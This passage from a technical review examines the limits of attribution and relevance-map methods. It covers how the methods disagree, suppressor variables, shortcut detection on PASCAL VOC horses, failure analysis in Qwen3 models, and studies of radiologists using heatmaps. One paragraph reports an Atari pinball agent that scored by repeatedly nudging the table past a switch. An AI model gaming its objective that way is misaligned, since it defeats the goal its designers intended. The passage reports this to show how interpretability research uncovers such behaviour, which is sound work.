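They also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three collections of small images. The tasks were to tell from a feature's score whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. In the main results, features moved by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values, were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. (LIME fits a linear model to the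 network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input.) On the images, every method was close to random guessing. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the experiments don't show whether scores summed over a whole object would do better.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply if one knows enough about the model. For a linear model, all the common methods recover the effect of any change. In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients from zero equal gradient × input, so dividing each score by its input gives the gradient, unless the input is zero. In the small network, dividing the scores −4 and 8 by their inputs gives the correct slopes, −4 and 4. The bends at 1.5 in the three functions require a bias, which real networks usually have.

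The theorem also doesn't contradict the deletion tests in which integrated gradients found important tokens better than chance. It concerns what happens near the original input, whereas those tests replace whole tokens with a filler, often the same as the baseline, and measure whether the scores give a useful order of removal.

It also does not limit what one can learn by running the model again. Runs at 1.9 and 2.1 distinguish the three functions, since the output goes from 0.9 to 1.1 for the rising function, stays the same for the flat one, and goes from 1.1 to 0.9 for the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then testing the model on it directly. For example, to find out whether a network relies on a watermark in X-ray images, one can vary the watermark's pixels and observe the output. To rule out an effect between the tested values, one also needs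 a limit on how steeply the output can change. Given such a limit, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may vary together, so this works only for a narrow question.

### When methods disagree

Users often see scores from several methods together. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that raw values from different methods were not comparable.

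The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both rankings, and sign agreement counts only those that have the same sign. In the small network, gradient × input and the z⁺ rule have a sign agreement of ½ for k = 2 but a rank agreement of 1, because both put x₂ first by absolute value.

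One study compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on several kinds of data. For a network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, the two methods that measure sensitivity (the gradient and SmoothGrad) agreed strongly with each other, as did the two that measure contribution (gradient × input and integrated gradients), but the two pairs disagreed strongly. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

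These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were a small recurrent network for text and ResNet-18 for photographs. In the same study, about 25 researchers and engineers were asked which of two conflicting explanations they would trust. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) still describes inconsistent token scores as a problem for users and compares the biases of six methods on BERT-based classifiers.

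Changes to the model's weights can add to the disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, by adding random noise to its attention weights. The versions' rankings of the tokens in a sentence had an average correlation of 0.637. The noise was meant to imitate separate training runs, but it was about twenty times as large as the changes from fine-tuning, so rankings from separately fine-tuned models would probably agree more closely.

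Agreement or disagreement between two methods does not show whether either is right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found moderate to strong agreement between SHAP and gradient methods, though for features inside a language model rather than input tokens. In the small network, gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero agree exactly, but both are wrong about the effect of removing x₁.

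### Inputs that cancel noise

A score can describe the network correctly and still lead to a false conclusion about the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model can use the patient's age to subtract this irrelevant variation. This makes age a suppressor variable, which means it improves the prediction despite having no statistical relation to the disease.

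The simplest version, from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, has two inputs. Let z be 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let η be the effect of age on blood pressure, which is independent of z. The inputs are

x₁ = z + η (blood pressure) and x₂ = η (age)

and the model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. Here are two sick patients, one old and one young:

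| Patient | η | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Young | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Age gets a large score for both patients, against the diagnosis in one case and for it in the other, although age on its own carries no information about the disease. A removal test would confirm that age matters. If we set x₂ to zero for the young patient, the output falls from 1 to −2 and the model classifies the patient as healthy.

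Wilming and colleagues worked out the case in which the two inputs share only part of their noise. The best possible classifier still needs a nonzero weight for the suppressor, which still scores as important on the gradient and removal tests. According to Haufe and colleagues, LRP, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME also score it as important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found that many popular methods did poorly on artificial data of this kind when judged by whether they gave importance only to inputs related to the label.

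What counts as an absent input affects the result too. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* distinguishes two common rules. One fills in absent inputs without regard to the known ones, and with an average of zero it gives the old patient Shapley values of 6 and −5. The other uses what the known inputs reveal about the absent ones. Suppose sick and healthy patients are equally common and η is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A blood pressure of 6 alone then gives an expected output of 0.24, while age alone gives 0. Averaging over both orders,

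R₁ = ½ · (0.24 + 1) = 0.62

R₂ = ½ · (0 + 0.76) = 0.38

Age now seems to support the diagnosis instead of opposing it, but its score is still not zero.

Haufe and colleagues want a nonzero score to imply a statistical relation to the label. They favour methods based on the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in this example. This requirement is right for someone looking for causes or signs of a disease, but a score of zero for age would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which inputs the model depends on. The distinction also matters in checks for discrimination. A hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex because sex predicts job performance in the data, or because the model uses it to remove a bias from a test result, and the score alone doesn't show which.

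### Faithfulness to a stated change

"Changing the patient's age" can mean two things. If the old patient's η rises by 1 in the real world, blood pressure and age both rise by 1 and the output stays at 1. If someone edits only the age entry in the model's input, the output falls to 0. The contribution of −5 is relevant only to the second change.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. Their first condition is that the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the set:

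|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second condition is that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, so that its response is not just extrapolation. They argue that standard training guarantees neither condition. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, but users care about large ones, and removal tests often use fillers the model has never seen.

We can check the first condition in the small network. The gradient exactly predicts the new output when one input changes by up to 0.1. Gradient × input is exact for setting x₂ to zero, but off by 4 for setting x₁ to zero. Every row of the first table that adds up to 4 is exact for setting both inputs to zero. Whether −4 is a faithful score for x₁ therefore depends on which change it is meant to predict.

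To meet the second condition, Madsen and colleagues trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so a masked token is a normal input for it. A token's score is how much the output's logit falls when they mask that token. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

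These scores are measured removal effects, not the result of a backward pass. When a single token is masked, the first condition holds by definition, because the score is the observed change. The single-token scores may not predict the effect of masking several tokens together. In the small network, the two inputs have removal effects of 0 and 8, which add up to 8, but removing both lowers the output by only 4.

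## What faults in models have relevance maps revealed?

A classifier can give the right answer by relying on a pattern that holds only in its own dataset. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem if the test images share the quirk of the training images, but a relevance map sometimes can. The best-documented case involves images of horses.

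### A source tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that compares small patches of a picture with 256 typical patterns and summarises the results for each of eight areas of the picture. A linear model then turns the summaries into a score for each class.

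The Fisher vector classifier and the network did almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%. But in their LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up.

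The maps suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

These edits were made to individual pictures, so they don't show what share of the correct answers depended on the tag. (Pasting the seal and the boat onto 40 shark photographs did give a rate for the killer whale error.) Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have used something else for those. The maps highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions, but removing a tag does not test whether hurdles affected the classifier's answers.

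Relevance on the horse in the network's map doesn't prove that the network recognised the horse, because the map came from the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Sixt and colleagues later found that, with this setting, maps of several networks hardly depended on the class. The edit shows only that the network did not need the tag.

For boats, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the water at the bottom of the picture. Boats in front of the water received negative scores because they hid it. A photograph of a shipwreck on land tested this reliance on water without any image editing. The photograph counted strongly against "boat" in the Fisher vector classifier, which chose "aeroplane", while the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the network.

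Lapuschkin and colleagues also measured the use of surroundings across all 20 classes, with the ratio

μ = (average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box) / (average positive relevance per pixel inside it)

A ratio of 1 means the surroundings count as much per pixel as the object. The network's ratio was much lower than the Fisher vector classifier's for most classes. The paper's explanation is that the Fisher vector classifier has separate inputs for each area of the picture, so it can easily learn a mark in a fixed corner, and that the network had already seen many zebras and horses in ImageNet.

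### Sorting the maps into groups

A person had to look at individual maps to find the tag, and doing so is impractical for a large dataset. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes an LRP map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering before anyone inspects them.

Spectral clustering starts with a table W that holds the similarity of every pair of maps. In its simplest version, it then forms the matrix

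L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps fall into k well-separated groups, L has k eigenvalues at or near zero, followed by a jump. Suppose two maps highlight the horse and two highlight the tag, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump after the second indicates two groups, and the eigenvector for 0.4, which is (1, 1, −1, −1), assigns each map to one of them.

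SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse pictures into four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and similar surroundings, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The tag formed two groups, presumably because shrinking pictures of different shapes to one size moves it to different places. A person still has to look at each group and decide what its maps have in common.

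Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so finding it again was an easy test. But SpRAy also exposed a fault they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and one group of maps had its relevance there. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output for aeroplanes changed strongly, which confirms that the padding affected the prediction.

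The same paper examined a network that played an Atari pinball game better than people do. The relevance maps did not highlight the flippers. Recordings of the game showed that the network moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball crossed the switch over and over. A real pinball machine would have stopped the game after a few such nudges. The maps showed the researchers where to look, and the recordings confirmed the behaviour without any edits to the input.

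### Models trained without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, looked for shortcuts in models that learn from images without labels. Such a model turns each image into a list of features that other programs build on, so one flaw can affect many applications. There is no class logit to explain, but one can explain why the model treats two images as similar. A common measure of similarity multiplies the features of the two images and adds up the products:

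s(x, x′) = Σₖ hₖ(x) · hₖ(x′)

BiLRP, an extension of LRP, divides this number among pairs of pixels, one from each image. It computes LRP scores for every feature in both images and combines them:

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rᵢ(hₖ, x) · Rⱼ(hₖ, x′)

The small network's features are h₁ and h₂. The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) have features (3, 1) and (3, 5), so their similarity is 3·3 + 1·5 = 14. Under the basic rule, the first input's scores are (1, 2) for h₁ and (3, −2) for h₂, and the second input's are (2, 1) for h₁ and (6, −1) for h₂.

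| | x₁ of the second input | x₂ of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ of the first input | 1·2 + 3·6 = 20 | 1·1 + 3·(−1) = −2 |
| x₂ of the first input | 2·2 + (−2)·6 = −8 | 2·1 + (−2)·(−1) = 4 |

The four scores add up to 14, and most of the similarity comes from the pair of x₁ values.

Relevance maps for chest X-rays suggested that a medical image model treated pairs of images as similar because both contained written annotations. A COVID-19 classifier built on the model's features did well overall but worse on X-rays from one of the two sources. This is consistent with reliance on annotations, although the sources may differ in other ways. The evidence is more direct for models that detect defective products. Their maps suggested that they responded to fine pixel noise, and when the researchers shrank the images with a method that smooths out this noise, the models missed more defects.

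### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Relevance maps can reveal a shortcut, but published discoveries don't show how often maps miss one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted signals in training images, such as a text tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. They then tested whether relevance maps and two other kinds of explanation would alert a user who did not know what to look for.

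The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the signal beforehand, especially when it was a blur. A map shows only where the relevance falls, so if it falls on a blurred background, the viewer can't tell whether the model used the blur or the grass. Someone who suspects the blur can sharpen the picture and run the model again, but then the discovery comes from the suspicion rather than the map.

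A visible signal is also easy to miss if only some pictures contain it. If a fifth of the horse photographs have tags, the chance that three randomly chosen ones have none is 0.8³, or 51%. If only 1% had tags, there would still be a 37% chance of finding none in 100 photographs. SpRAy reduces this risk by covering every picture, but it groups maps by where their relevance lies, so a mark whose position varies between pictures may not form a group. SpRAy showed that it can find an unsuspected fault when it found the padding, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it detects such faults.

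Adebayo and colleagues also found that relevance maps sometimes wrongly indicated that a model depended on a planted signal. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and run the model again, but not enough to conclude that the model relies on it.

### Wrong tokens in language models

Researchers can often start from a language model's known failure and look for what led to it. Tan and colleagues did this using AttnLRP with a contrastive target, so positive scores mark words that favoured the first wrong token over one that would have corrected the answer. They studied small open models from the Qwen3 family, mostly the 0.6-billion-parameter version, on four benchmarks.

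| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share suitable for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Four large language models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the proposals. Most failures were then excluded, mainly because no single replacement token produced a correct answer. On IFEval, this reason alone excluded 67% of the cases. The results therefore cover roughly a fifth of the failures, those that replacing one token could correct, and largely omit errors that build up over several steps of reasoning.

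On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the researchers could understand most of the remaining failures from the map of the input alone. In one, the model had to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against that choice, as it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

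Many mathematics failures remained unexplained. In one, the model was approximating 1.0175²⁰ and had written 1.4, but its next digit was 0 instead of 1. The error lies in a calculation inside the network, so no word in the prompt would account for it.

An appendix gives counts for three of the benchmarks, excluding GAIA2. Of 57 suitable failures, 34 (60%) showed a clue in the input map and 23 did not. The appendix describes the 57 as all the suitable cases, but the table's percentages imply about 145 for these three benchmarks, so the sample size is unclear.

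For the 23 cases, Tan and colleagues also built attribution graphs, which show how relevance passes between tokens from layer to layer. They computed the links by taking a token's relevance in an upper layer as a new target and running a backward pass from it to a lower layer. In one case, the model had finished repeating a request and should have opened a pair of angle brackets, but it wrote "First", a word from the prompt. In the graph, the influence of the prompt's bracket overtook that of its "First" at layer 16, then fell behind in the later layers. The graph shows the course of the error in more detail, but the researchers did not change those later layers to see whether the answer would improve.

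Two people judged whether each map "explained" a failure. Before they discussed their criteria, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. Agreement after the discussion was measured only on EvalPlus, where it was 88%.

The direct test masked the highest-scoring tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Across 60 errors, this took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the version of LRP that holds attention fixed, and 3.7 with the plain gradient, which failed in 3% of cases. The high-scoring tokens therefore contributed to the errors. However, a model that stops preferring the wrong token does not necessarily choose the right one, and the test did not compare these methods with masking tokens in random order.

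Masking also cannot confirm the most common diagnosis, that the model gave a relevant word too little weight, as with "commas". Removing a word that had little influence won't show that it should have had more. Testing that would require strengthening the word's influence and seeing whether the comma disappears.

Tan and colleagues ran larger models on the same IFEval failures from the small model. The larger models usually preferred the right token, and the relevance of the instruction, the task description and the answer so far all turned negative. This is partly built in, because the scores are meant to divide the logit difference, so their total should tend to turn negative when that difference does. The more informative result is that the instruction itself now counted against the error. In the failures that the larger models did not correct, relevance was distributed almost as it was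 in the small model.

### Changing the relevance during generation

In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) try to correct a model's answer by changing its relevance scores while the model is still writing. They do this for models that answer questions about images or sound, which turn the image or recording into tokens and process them together with the words of the question. These models sometimes describe objects that are not there. In a sample of 100 questions given to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, only about a tenth of the relevance fell on the image, which suggested that the model was relying mostly on learned language patterns.

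Their method is called LIME, for Learning Inference-time Modality Enhancement, and has nothing to do with the explanation method of the same name. Before each new token, it computes AttnLRP scores for the inputs, divides them by a constant and turns them into positive shares sᵢ with softmax. It then adjusts the model's keys and values in several small steps to reduce

−(1/|P|) · Σ ln sᵢ (over the image tokens P) + λ · KL

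The first term falls as relevance shifts from the text to the image tokens. KL measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ controls how strongly the method penalizes this movement. The method discards its adjustments after each token, so the model's weights never change.

The main benchmark, POPE, tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a photograph. LIME raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best earlier method that needs no training reached 87.0%, so most of the gain was already available without relevance scores. With a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose only from 85.3% to 86.4%. When LLaVA described whole photographs, the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of present objects that the descriptions covered also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy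 on questions about sounds rose from 56.2% to 63.4% in the easiest condition.

The better evidence that the method works comes from controls in which Allouche and Keshet kept the optimisation the same but changed which tokens it favoured. A rise in image relevance is not evidence of this, because the method optimises for it.

| Change to the relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| Increased for random tokens | 83.35% |
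| Increased for all image tokens | 90.44% |
| Decreased for all image tokens | 82.65% |
| Increased for the region of the object | 92.12% |
| Decreased for the region of the object | 79.82% |

Favouring random tokens had almost no effect, so disturbing the model is not enough to improve it. The last two rows show that the object's own region matters most, as expected if the scores reflect what the model uses. The experiment changes the model's internal state, and its results support the idea that some of the errors occur because the model uses the image too little.

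However, the researchers describe these control questions as asking only about objects that are present, so the correct answer is always "yes". An error would then mean overlooking an object, not inventing one, and anything that made the model say "yes" more often would improve its score. The published figures don't quite fit that description. If every correct answer were "yes", an accuracy of 83.24% would give an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 90.9%, but the paper reports 83.12%. The gains on the full benchmark, which also asks about absent objects, don't have this problem.

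LIME slows the model and uses more memory because each adjustment step has to differentiate through the relevance computation. With seven steps per token, LLaVA's speed fell from 3.02 to 0.32 tokens per second, and peak memory rose from 26 to 35 gigabytes. On the POPE questions used for this comparison, LIME reached 90.3% accuracy. MemVR, which feeds visual information back into the model without computing relevance, reached 88.5% and slowed the model by only 4%.

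## Do relevance maps help people judge a model's predictions?

The researchers who found the tag on the horse photographs could edit a picture and run the classifier again, but a doctor who sees a relevance map on an X-ray usually has only the map, the image and the model's answer. The map might help the doctor predict how the model will treat other images, notice when it is wrong, or make a better diagnosis. It can help with one of these and not the others. Someone may learn from maps that a classifier calls every animal on snow a wolf, and so predict its answers, but still be unable to tell a husky from a wolf.

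### Predicting the model's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether relevance maps teach people to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. While studying, some groups saw relevance maps, one group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that mark eye-catching parts of a photograph without using the classifier. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because a map can reveal the answer without teaching anything about the model.

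There were three tasks. In the first, the classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it separated the leaves of two plant families that laypeople can hardly tell apart. In the third, ResNet-50 had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and half of the pictures shown were ones it had got wrong. Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 online workers and analysed 723 of them in these experiments, about 30 per group. They measured a map's usefulness by the ratio

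utility = (accuracy after training with maps) / (accuracy after training without maps)

averaged over the three rounds.

| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
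| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Grad-CAM had the largest effect. People who had studied its maps of huskies and wolves predicted 82.5% of the model's answers on average, against 61.6% for people who had seen no maps, a gain of about one and a half images out of seven. SmoothGrad and occlusion also helped significantly on this task. On leaves, the significant gains came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but they shrank with practice. The gradient's advantage fell from 13 percentage points in the first round to 4 in the third, mainly because the group without maps improved.

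No method helped with the fox task. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there, such as the width of the ears or their pointed tips. Consistent with this, the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike on the fox task, and greater similarity correlated with lower utility across methods and tasks. With only three tasks, though, any other difference between the fox task and the other two could produce the same pattern.

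They also compared each method's utility with its result on the deletion test and found at most a weak relation, possibly a negative one. Six methods per task are too few to show that faithful maps are less useful, but the result does mean that a good deletion score is not evidence that people will learn anything from the map.

### Noticing that an answer is wrong

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Of the four, only Grad-CAM uses a backward pass. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with the Grad-CAM map for the classifier's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers withheld the species names so that participants had to rely on the map.

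Participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Suppose a bird classifier is right 80% of the time. Among the predictions that people accept, the share of correct ones is then

0.8 · 0.724 / (0.8 · 0.724 + 0.2 · 0.672) = 0.81

Their judgement has raised the reliability of the accepted answers from 80% to 81%. With the ImageNet figures, it rises to 84%.

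Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The first task shows that people trusted many wrong predictions, but not that the maps caused it. No group judged the predictions without maps, because with the names withheld they would have had no basis for judging, so the study compares participants' answers with guessing instead. Participants may have tended to say "correct" whatever they saw. Their confidence had almost no correlation with how well the map located the object, so maps that located the bird well were not especially persuasive.

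Participants did value explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones such as driving. People would therefore give up more accuracy for explanations when errors would do more harm, although the question was hypothetical.

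### Deciding with a map

Another task in *HIVE* is closer to making a decision. Participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and tried to pick the map for the correct class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Photographs | Question | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
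| Birds | Which class did the classifier choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | Which class is correct? | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | Which class did the classifier choose? | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The 71.2% is a success, since most participants were not bird experts and had no names to help them. But when the classifier was wrong, participants found the right species no more often than chance, though they still identified the classifier's choice about twice as often as chance. The maps gave participants information about the classifier's preference, as faithful maps should, but following that preference leads to the right answer only when the classifier is right.

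Unlike these participants, radiologists can check a map against their own knowledge. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) describes an experiment with three radiologists, one with more than ten years' experience and two in training. They looked for pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, in 160 chest X-rays. They gave one judgement after seeing the X-ray and the model's prediction, and another after also seeing a map. Comparing the two judgements separates the map's effect from the prediction's.

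Of the 160 maps, 70 came from Grad-CAM and 70 from TMME, an attention-based method for transformers. Ten more were drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax, and ten were random patterns. The outline maps are a control because they look right but contain no information about the model. If radiologists rate them as useful, they are rewarding the maps for matching the disease rather than for explaining the model.

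Everyone sees the cases first without the map and then with it, a weakness that Colin and colleagues criticise in earlier work. A second look at an X-ray can change a diagnosis even if the map adds nothing. The groups are also small. If maps changed one diagnosis in twenty, each radiologist would change only three or four of the 70 judgements made with each method.

### Maps against radiologists' markings

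If a map marks the same area as a radiologist, a doctor may take this to confirm the diagnosis. In a 2022 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues tested how often maps and radiologists agree. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that they applied seven methods, including LRP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, to three convolutional architectures. The networks classified chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, for ten conditions.

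The maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. According to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*, some clinics already used such maps for quality assurance, and Rajpurkar warned that they were not reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions. *XBench* (2025), a benchmark for chest X-ray models, reports that maps often miss small abnormalities in particular. Coarse grids are one possible explanation. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell of a 14 × 14 grid is 2.5 cm wide, so a nodule 1 cm across is less than half as wide as a cell.

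A doctor cannot use such maps to confirm where the disease is, even if the maps are faithful and the networks used other parts of the X-ray.

Later work has turned to vision-language models, which take in an image and text and answer in words. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared maps for several such models with radiologists' outlines on 643 cases. No method put more than 22% of its map's total inside the outline. One method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, and so involves a backward pass. It placed its highest point inside the outline more often than any other method, in 44% to 51% of cases, but put at most 20% of its total there.

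Such percentages depend on the size of the outlines, so the paper also tested marked regions moved to wrong places. On another set of 637 X-rays, MedGemma, a medical model from Google, put 3.7% of its attention weight in the true box, 4.2% in a shifted box and 5.2% in a random box far away. Two classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays did much better. Their maps agreed with the true outlines significantly more than with shuffled ones on every measure, so a positive result is possible with chest X-rays and these measures.

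### Disease in its usual place

A map can agree with radiologists even if it doesn't depend on the image. Suppose a disease appears at the top of the lung in 90 of 100 patients and elsewhere in the other ten. A template that always marks the top of the lung is right 90 times. A map that does depend on the image might be right in 85 of the typical cases and eight of the unusual ones. The totals, 90 and 93, hardly differ, but the template is right in none of the unusual cases, while the map is right in 80% of them.

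Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad made this comparison for four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) in a study accepted at MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), reports that they used three public datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax. In typical cases, the models' maps located disease no better than simple templates built from average positions. Only the unusual cases gave evidence that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma were following the particular X-ray.

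iXBT describes the maps as attention maps. If that is right, they come from the forward pass and say little directly about gradients or LRP. The template test applies to any kind of map, however, and so does the danger for a doctor, who needs the map most when the disease is in an unexpected place.

The researchers also suspect that the models make the diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap. The New Indian Express reports that localisation got worse when they removed diagnostic information. A model that has identified a disease can mark where it usually occurs. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in *Beyond Diagnosis*, which tested how well multimodal language models locate disease. GPT-4, now an old model, did well on conditions with a fixed position in the body and poorly on those that vary in position.

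### What radiologists prefer

In the Hyderabad study, MAIRA-2's maps overlapped most with the marked regions, and MedGemma's came second. But two radiologists who judged maps from 124 cases both rated MedGemma's higher. The researchers think a broader map can be more useful because radiologists also want to see the tissue around an abnormality, to judge how far the disease extends.

Overlap measures penalise broad maps, even those that cover the whole marked region. A common measure divides the area that the map and the marked region share by the area they cover together. If a lesion is 100 pixels, a 100-pixel map that covers 70 of the lesion's pixels scores 70/130 = 0.54, while a 400-pixel map that covers the whole lesion scores only 100/400 = 0.25.

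The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial radiology model, similarly argues that overlap is the wrong measure for an attention map. It instead counts how often the model attends to the relevant region and reports a rate of 90.2% for chest X-rays. This measure penalizes broad maps less than overlap does, but it also makes it easier for a fixed template to score well.

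Radiologists' ratings sometimes agree with overlap. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heatmaps from an image-generating model from 1 to 5 without seeing the reference boxes. Their ratings correlated with overlap at 0.46 and 0.43, and with a measure of how strongly the marked region stands out from its surroundings at 0.60 and 0.54. They tended to rate better-placed maps higher, though much of the variation in their ratings had other causes. This result is compatible with cases where ratings and overlap conflict, because overlap may separate good maps from bad ones within one method but be misleading for a method whose maps are all broad.

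### When a convincing map misleads

Overlap and ratings both compare a map with the expert's view of the disease, not with what the model used. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), a radiologist graded 116 attention maps on a scale from 1 (a hot spot on unrelated anatomy or medical hardware) to 5 (a hot spot centred on the disease). If a model detects pneumothorax by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, this scale would give a 1 to a faithful map, which marks the drain, and a 5 to a misleading map that marks the collapsed lung.

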